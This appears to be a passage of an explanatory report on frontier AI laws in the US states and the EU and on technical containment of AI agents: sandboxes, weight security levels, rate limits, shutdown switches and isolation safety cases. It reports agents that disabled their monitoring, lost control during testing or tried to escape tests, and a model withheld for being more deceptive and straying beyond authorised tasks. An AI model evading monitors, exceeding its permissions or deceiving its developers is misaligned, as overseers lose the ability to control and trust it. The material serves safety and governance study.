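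The experts called their approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in the wrong policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. More evidence would make this choice easier, but the companies hold most of the evidence and expertise. So the state trusts them to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose those precautions and explain why they think they work. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the findings when writing later laws.

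This is much the same as Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation. Such regulation depends on checking, though, and SB 53 relies much more on trust. The Office of Emergency Services has to review incident reports, but the Act doesn't empower it to test models or inspect developers' records. Singer and co-authors think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

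Disclosure can also work without a regulator if other people act on it. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois version of the law to federal securities rules, which require companies to publish information and leave buyers to judge it. The comparison is accurate, but it also shows a weakness in the law. Investors can sell their shares if they dislike a company's accounts, but someone whose hospital goes offline because of an escaped agent may never have been the developer's customer and so had no business to take elsewhere.

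The first official figures are due from January 2027, when the office must start publishing an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The state's Department of Technology must also advise each year on whether the Act's definitions of a frontier model and its developer need updating. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend the Act to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

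### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Amendments brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, originally a different kind of law, close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, then signed those changes on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

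New York's law differs from California's on reporting and supervision. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The law also creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. It could make a vague duty more precise as the technology changes, without waiting for the legislature.

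Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law with such a requirement. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the framework requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result.

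The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Under the bill as written in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The public and the state both receive a redacted report. An auditor may find that a company has broken its framework, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

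The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as a set, probably an intentional one, in which California supplies the disclosure duties, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audits. It also argues that the laws together bring American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data. It sets further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is in this category. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and evaluate the models, including by trying to make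 them misbehave. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which outside experts drew up for the Commission. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Like SB 53, the safety and security chapter requires a safety framework and a report on each model, but the report goes to the AI Office. Its rules on incidents are also much more specific than SB 53's. A developer has two days to make an initial report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt), ten for a death, and fifteen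 for other serious harm.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (framework and audits 2028) | August 2025 (enforcement August 2026) |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | Attorney general and emergency agency | European Commission |
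| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |

The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million, while Illinois could fine it at most $3 million for a repeat violation. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. The state laws include no comparable power to restrict or withdraw a model.

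### The stalled Senate draft

In September 2026, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators were working on a federal "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

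A duty of care would be a large change from SB 53, which a developer can satisfy by following its own plan, however modest. Someone other than the developer would decide whether the plan itself was adequate. The drawback, as is usual with open standards, is that developers might learn too late what counts as reasonable.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, so a weak federal duty could leave developers with fewer requirements than they have now. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts, while Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to run them.

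Nobody had published a text by 14 September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A separate federal draft, the Great American AI Act, is less ambitious, and its prospects are also uncertain. Its provisions on frontier models closely follow the three state laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

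### How companies scored on voluntary promises

Before any of these laws existed, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

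A zero here means that the company had shown no evidence of protecting its weights, though it may have done so. Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, because the details would help a thief. The low score is therefore weak evidence of bad security. It is much better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their promise, and companies are under little pressure to keep a promise that nobody can check.

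*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded the content of twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had stated a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, or which model capabilities would make it pause development.

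Those criteria come from older industries and may require more precision than AI developers can yet provide. But the result matters more since SB 53, because the Act requires developers to follow their frameworks without improving those frameworks. If a framework doesn't specify when the company would pause, the company can continue without violating it.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

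In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. In September the group accused OpenAI of violating the Act at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. In the framework, the company committed to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, each of which required certain safeguards.

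OpenAI then released a preview of its GPT-5.6 model in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards assigned a tier for any of the four risks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but that a company then has to follow the rules it chose.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company called that policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

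Whether the missing tiers breach SB 53 depends largely on which document the Act obliges OpenAI to follow. Nolan and Forlini treat the Frontier Governance Framework as the policy that the law requires. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls it a voluntary structure designed to align with the three state laws. If Nolan and Forlini are right, the missing tiers are hard to reconcile with the Act. OpenAI might have assigned them privately, but the Act also requires a transparency report to summarise the assessments made under the framework and their results.

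OpenAI's position is stronger if the older policy is the binding one, but it would then have to show that this policy covers everything on the Act's list, including the risk of a model evading oversight. Either way, three proven violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing two sets of public documents. This counts in the law's favour, because the comparison would have been impossible without a published framework. But the method can only detect a company's failure to publish something. It can't show whether a published assessment was honest or whether the promised safeguards were switched on.

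### The lack of outside audits

An auditor could find out whether a developer follows the rules, but no American state will require an audit until 2028. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to report the extent of their involvement, but it can comply by reporting that there was none.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses the company of failing to comply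 with its own internal policies and of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence.

OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and was engaging constructively with the attorney general.

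Even if the figures are right, failing to disclose the 50 or more incidents did not necessarily violate SB 53. A loss of control that injures nobody is reportable only if it meets one of the Act's other definitions, so a developer could hide most of its near misses from the public and still comply. In aviation and nuclear power, serious accidents are so rare that near misses are among the main things regulators learn from.

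The choice of law also suggests that the attorney general wants more than fines. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, whereas the attorney general wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but there could be many violations, and a court order can affect a company for much longer than a fine.

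### Rules that begin at release

Critics of frontier AI law often say that it concentrates on public release, while the risky period may come earlier. The lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them when it trains and experiments with models internally. If so, the unreleased version of a model can be more dangerous than the public one. According to Boone, the lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

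SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and the developer can be fined for departing from that explanation. But the transparency report, the only document about a particular model that the public is entitled to see, is not due until the developer makes the model available to a third party. A developer could therefore use a model for months to write code and run experiments before publishing anything about it.

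In the meantime, the developer sends the state a confidential summary every three months of whatever assessments it has chosen to make. A company may train and replace a model in that time. The developer also decides first whether an event was a critical safety incident. Agents that disable their monitoring might fit the Act's fourth category, but only if they used deception and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has an interest in concluding that there was no such increase in risk.

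The Senate draft would have the same gap if its main power were to block a release. A decision in September about whether customers may use an agent can't stop it from breaking out of a test in June. One duty under the EU law can begin earlier, before training has finished. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold, so the Commission at least knows that the model exists.

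Extending disclosure rules to models used internally has drawbacks, though. A public report on an unfinished model could reveal a company's research plans to competitors or its weaknesses to attackers. Developers also change their internal models constantly, so requiring a report on each version could create a lot of paperwork with little safety benefit. A confidential notice to a regulator with enough staff to read it would avoid most of these problems, and is closer to what SB 53 already requires than a new public report would be.

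### When companies restrain themselves

Companies sometimes act on their own standards even when this hurts their business. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

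SB 53 sets no pass mark for such tests, so OpenAI was applying its own standard when it gave up a planned product. It is unclear how much OpenAI lost by this, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, perhaps a month after the planned release. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, since the Hugging Face breach had happened two months earlier and a state investigation was just beginning. The decision shows that an internal standard can stop a release, but not that it would have done so without that pressure.

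On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

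That waiting period is short, but it applies to internal use, which a law based on release does not cover. It is also voluntary, so Anthropic can drop it at any time unless the company writes it into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

Anthropic's six-week training delay will probably make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the delay and gave a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not agreed to stop. The estimate covers only timing, so it would not include the benefit if Anthropic spends the six weeks making its next model harder to steal or its test environments harder to escape.

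## How technical containment works

Because containment has to hold whatever the AI system tries to do, its designers cannot count on good behaviour to cover a gap. Any containment needs five things:

1. a statement of what must not happen, such as a copy of the model weights leaving the company's servers
2. a boundary around the system
3. a complete list of the channels through which anything may cross that boundary
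4. a way to notice a breach
5. a way to stop the system

It is important to state what a boundary must keep in, because a boundary that stops one thing may not stop another. A slow network connection may keep in a model with several terabytes of weights, but a password will pass through it in an instant. The list of channels through which something could get out is probably the hardest part to get right, because any channel left off it will go unmonitored.

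### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on this problem long before AI agents existed. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, as a person might do today with tax software. Operating systems could already stop such a program from opening files it was not authorized to read. But the program must read some of the customer's data to do its job, and it might pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

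A contract would be a poor remedy for a program that leaks its customer's data. The customer can use wrong answers as evidence in a claim for compensation, but will generally see no sign of a leak. Lampson looked for a technical safeguard because breaches of a rule against leaking would generally go undetected.

The simplest safeguard is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because a program can hardly run without asking the operating system for something, and even innocent-looking requests can leak information. A more useful rule, "transitivity", requires that if a confined program calls another program the customer does not trust, that second program must be confined too. Nobody can confine the operating system itself, so the customer has to trust it to block every channel through which information could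 leak.

Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak information into three kinds. *Storage channels* are places where one program can write and another can read. *Legitimate channels* send something to the program's owner, such as the bill for using it, but might carry more than they should. *Covert channels* were never intended to carry information. For example, other users can observe how the program affects the computer's speed. The operating system's designers have to list and block every channel, but Lampson doubted that there would be a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

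A program can leak information through its bill, but the bill reveals nothing new if the customer can calculate it in advance from published prices. Covert channels are harder to close, because doing so may mean deliberately slowing the program down. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson found that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson had suggested limiting how much information a covert channel could carry. Developers now use a version of that idea to protect model weights.

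Lampson was concerned only with information leaks, whereas an AI agent can also delete files, spend money or change other systems. One of his basic conditions, that a confined program must remember nothing from one use to the next, is also hard to apply to agents. An agent needs memory to work through a long task, so to meet this condition its owner has to wipe that memory between jobs, along with anything useful the agent has learned.

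### Isolated computing environments

A sandbox limits which files a system can read, what it can change and what it can run. In the lightest kind, the system shares an operating system with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine gives it an operating system of its own, and an air gap puts it on separate computers with no network connection to the outside. Each step leaves fewer shared parts that could fail. But the owner of even the strictest sandbox has to trust something, whether it is the software that divides a computer into virtual machines or the hardware underneath. (Controls built into the chips can make that trusted part smaller.)

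*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what strict isolation might look like at a frontier developer. The draft standard is meant to stop the most capable states, assumed to have the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The developer's whole research network would be air-gapped. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the most sensitive models and as little other software as possible. Code could run in an enclave only after passing tests and receiving a cryptographic signature, so a researcher could not try out a few lines on the spot. Models could still write and run their own experiments, but on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

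Technical containment would be expensive and inconvenient. Staff would work in shielded, mostly windowless rooms without wireless devices. They would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A model on an air-gapped network also cannot serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues expect this last limitation to matter less over time, because they think a developer will get more of a model's value from using it for research than from selling access to it.

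### Network access and permissions

Most agents need some contact with the outside world, so their owners restrict connections instead of cutting them. An allow-list blocks every destination or program except those on it. A block-list stops only what is on it, so it misses any harmful item that nobody thought to include. Permissions similarly restrict access to files, databases and accounts. Under the principle of "least privilege", an agent gets only the access its current task requires and loses it when the task ends.

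Such restrictions work only if each permitted destination is safe, as Lampson's transitivity rule implies, and the permissions are safe in combination. An agent that can both read customer records and send email can do more harm than it could with either permission alone. Thiergart and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI chips, where an attacker may be able to extract data by combining individually authorised operations.

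Incoming data also needs checking, because a file from outside can contain malicious code or text written to mislead the agent. Under the draft standard, all outside data would wait in a physically separate staging area until automated screening cleared it, and people would review anything it flagged. However, according to the draft, no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

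These restrictions depend on an allow-list that somebody has to keep up to date, and the agent stalls whenever it needs something that is not on the list.

### Protecting the model weights

A sandbox is of little use if somebody can copy the model's weights and run them elsewhere. Weights are an attractive target because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists and defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should probably stop. To claim a level, a company must also meet the requirements of the levels below it.

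| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Restricted software for handling weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output rate enforced by hardware, four independent layers |
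| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and suggested that critical measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Companies do not publish which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few are starting on SL4.

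The specialists mostly agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but not about the top levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND designed these levels to stop human thieves, but an AI agent working inside a company has some of the same access as an employee. The draft SL5 standard therefore treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. It notes that many defences against spies would also work against such a model, but this version includes no measures specifically to stop one.

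The limit on output rate is the modern form of Lampson's cheaper alternative. Copying a file takes at least

*t* = *S* / *r*

where *S* is its size and *r* is the fastest rate at which data can leave. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte a second. A full copy would take two million seconds, or about 23 days. If the security team noticed after one day, the thief would have about 4% of the weights, which would not be a working model.

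How much a limit disrupts legitimate use depends on how much other data has to leave by the same route. If each customer receives 200 bytes of text a second, a limit of one megabyte a second allows for 5,000 customers at once. Raising it to ten megabytes a second would allow for 50,000 but shorten the copying time to just over two days. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

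A rate limit also has to apply to every exit, because a thief can use several at once. It doesn't protect small secrets. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the design of the network that the weights fit into, and leave with it. Weight security is also irrelevant to models whose developers publish the weights.

### Shutting the system down

The barriers described so far limit what a system can reach, whereas a shutdown limits how long it can act. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish between filtering, which blocks a dangerous action before it happens, and "catch-and-contain", which lets the system act and shuts it down after somebody or something identifies a bad action. Catch-and-contain interferes less with ordinary work, but some harm occurs before the system stops. If the harm accumulates steadily, the total is

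*H* = *h* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *h* is the harm per minute, *t*₁ the time it takes to notice and *t*₂ the time it takes to stop the system.

An agent might wrongly overwrite 50 customer records a minute. If an alarm goes off after four minutes and the engineer on call takes another 26 to respond, the company loses 1,500 records. Even if the alarm went off instantly, the company would lose 1,300, because most of the delay is in the response. An automatic switch that stopped the agent one minute after the original alarm would reduce the loss to 250. However, it would also stop the agent on every false alarm, and a sudden stop can leave a job half finished. Slowing the agent down or suspending one of its permissions may be enough while somebody investigates.

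Containment fails if the agent can interfere with the alarm or the switch, so both need to run on systems that the agent cannot change. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI announced in October that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. The switch also has to stop everything the agent has started and cancel its passwords and other credentials, but it cannot stop a copy running on somebody else's computers. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done, so the company also needs backups.

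### An agent that has to download packages

These barriers affect common jobs for agents, such as software repair. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its billing software, which relies on packages, ready-made code that other people publish online. To fix it in the usual way, the agent needs five permissions.

| What the agent needs to do | What the permission exposes | A narrower version |
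|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | The company's code and any passwords left in it | This project only, with passwords removed |
| Edit files | Other people's work | A disposable copy |
| Run the software and its tests | The machine and whatever it can reach | A sandbox with invented customer data |
| Download packages | A connection to the outside, and unfamiliar code coming in | An internal store of approved packages |
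| Submit the fix | The live billing system | A proposal that a person reviews |

The narrower versions of the first three permissions have fairly few drawbacks. Removing passwords from code is good practice anyway, and they are commonly left there. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 in every 1,000 sets of changes on the code-sharing site GitHub contain unprotected secrets. Tests rarely need real customers' bank details, though invented data may fail to reproduce some faults.

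Downloading is harder to contain. Permission to download also lets information out, because a download starts with a request, and the package then runs with whatever access the agent has. If the agent downloads through a company server, the transitivity rule applies to that server. If the server can reach the internet on the agent's behalf, it is part of the boundary, and the company has to protect and monitor it as carefully as the sandbox. A server that only hands out packages already stored on it is much easier to defend.

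How much usefulness the company gives up depends on the mix of jobs. In this invented example, it has 100 faults to fix. The agent can fix 55 with packages already installed in the sandbox. Another 25 need something from the internal store, 15 need a public package the company has never approved, and 5 need documentation from elsewhere on the web.

| Network access | Faults the agent can fix |
|---|---|
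| The whole internet | 100 |
| The public package site only | 95 |
| The internal store only | 80 |
| None | 55 |

When the agent is restricted to the public package site, it completes five fewer repairs but can no longer reach almost any other destination on the internet, which is a good tradeoff. Restricting it to the internal store loses another 15 repairs, though the company can recover those by letting the agent request packages and having somebody check each one first. At an hour per check, that takes 15 hours of skilled work. Cutting the last connection loses 25 more repairs and removes only the agent's access to a server the company already controls. That may be worthwhile for a model that could do catastrophic harm, but probably not for an ordinary coding assistant.

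If the company also stops the agent from running code, the agent can still suggest fixes but cannot test them. A person then has to test all 100 and may save little time compared with doing the repairs alone.

Even without a network connection, an AI system fixing billing software in a sandbox can affect systems outside it through the fix itself, which has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Once somebody installs the fix, it runs on the live billing system, so safety depends on the review before installation.

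### The isolation argument

A developer that relies on containment must be able to explain why it is enough. Companies in several British industries justify the safety of their systems with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to AI. The developer breaks down the vague aim of avoiding catastrophe into specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the server, and then argues that each is sufficiently unlikely.

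For a contained system, the isolation argument has two premises:

1. The system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels.
2. The system cannot bring about an unacceptable outcome by acting through those channels.

If both are true and the weights are secure, the system cannot cause the unacceptable outcome, however badly it behaves.

The billing agent on the internal store has two channels, the store and the proposed fix. Engineers can support the first premise by inspecting the sandbox and trying to find other ways out. The second premise is about the agent's abilities, so it requires different evidence. The developer has to show, among other things, that the agent could not write a harmful fix that the reviewer would accept.

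Clymer and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent will use the best strategy available to it. A "red team", whose job is to think like an attacker, works out which strategies the agent might use and designs tasks that any agent able to carry out those strategies could also do. If the agent fails the tasks even after training on them, that is evidence for the second premise. The red team has some advantages over the agent, since it knows the defences and can try again after a failure. But an agent with superhuman abilities might think of plans that the red team has not considered.

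The paper rates the isolation argument on three scales. Its practicality is strong, meaning that developers could use it without a research breakthrough. Its maximum strength is also strong, because a developer can leave a wide margin between what a system can do and what it would need to do to cause harm. Its scalability, or how well it applies to very powerful AI, is "weak" in the summary of ratings but "moderate" in the discussion underneath. The paper's reason is that most cognitive work requires interaction with the world, so isolated systems could not automate even half of it. The billing agent with no network has the same limitation on a small scale.

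These ratings date from March 2024, and agents have become far more capable since. That affects the second premise more than the first, because a better model in the same sandbox has the same channels but may be able to do more through them.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding the argument is. If *p*₁ is the probability that the first premise is false and *p*₂ the probability that the second is, then

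probability of an unacceptable outcome ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe over the period a system is in use. A developer that sees a 1% chance of having missed a channel cannot use the isolation argument alone to show that its risk is that low, even if the second premise is certain. It would also need evidence that a missed channel would not lead to disaster, for example because there is a second barrier. Such probabilities are also hard to estimate with confidence.

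### What containment requires of an organisation

Containment is one of several layers of AI safety. Others include assessing what a model can do, training it to behave well, and preparing society for the failures that get through. Containment itself includes both technical and operational measures. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into four categories: technical, operational, governance, and transparency. They classed model and infrastructure security as technical, and access management, incident response, testing, and monitoring as operational.

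That division usefully corrects the safety engineer's ranking of barriers above procedures, because containing a frontier model takes a lot of human attention.

Specialists have to do much of the work of containment. RAND's security level 2 (SL2) requires qualified security staff to be available at all times, and by SL4 the team must have experience with state-backed attackers and be able to find unknown software flaws itself. The draft SL5 standard would require two authorised people to approve the most sensitive operations on protected models, so that one dishonest or blackmailed employee could not act alone. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

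Staff also have to patch the software that forms the barriers. RAND counts almost 30,000 "critical" flaws publicly reported in a decade, and attackers often use old ones. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a program on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. Isolation can slow patching, because the company has to screen each update, like any other outside data, before letting it in. Patches also can't fix flaws that the software's maker hasn't discovered. A 2017 RAND study found that after an attacker discovered such a flaw, a median of five years passed before an outsider found it too. These undiscovered flaws are the main reason for requiring several independent layers.

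People who build a barrier tend to test it against the failures they have already thought of, so a company needs outsiders to attack it as well. SL3 calls for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. That access lets the team also test what a disloyal employee could do. At SL4, the company has to keep trying to extract its own weights, by hand and with automated tools. Testers learn where the weaknesses are, so the company has to vet them too.

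Thiergart and colleagues want a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Building a shielded facility or persuading a chip maker to redesign its products takes longer than that, so the developer would have to start this work years earlier and pay for protection it might never need.

Finally, managers have to be willing to stop work. An alarm is useless if nobody dares to interrupt an important training run. At SL4, the security team must have enough power to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want. SL5 puts security well ahead of keeping the service running. In RAND's example, staff may not connect an outside device to diagnose a critical fault on the isolated network, even if an engineer with a laptop could find the problem in minutes and customers have to wait for hours instead.

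## How far containment can be guaranteed

A mathematical proof that containment will hold would give more assurance than any amount of testing. Computer scientists have shown that some such proofs are impossible, but this result rules out less than it seems to. Engineers can already prove useful facts about the software that barriers depend on, and developers have begun to measure what a model does when a barrier has a gap.

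### The argument from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) consider an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. That strategy needs a procedure, which they call Harm, that can determine for any program and input whether running the program would hurt anyone.

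Their proof that no such procedure can exist relies on an older result. Some programs finish and others run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, which of the two will happen. (If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted.) This is the halting problem, and the argument about harm reduces to it:

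1. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has finished, does something harmful.
4. If T finishes, HaltHarm causes harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. A "yes" means that T finishes, and a "no" means that it runs forever.
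6. Harm has therefore solved the halting problem for T, which could be any program at all. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

For example, T might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous, Harm would then have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory.

The proof so far is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program a computer can, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They add that the difficulty extends beyond harm, because under Rice's theorem (1953) no general procedure can decide any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. They suggest that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence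 had arrived.

### What the argument leaves open

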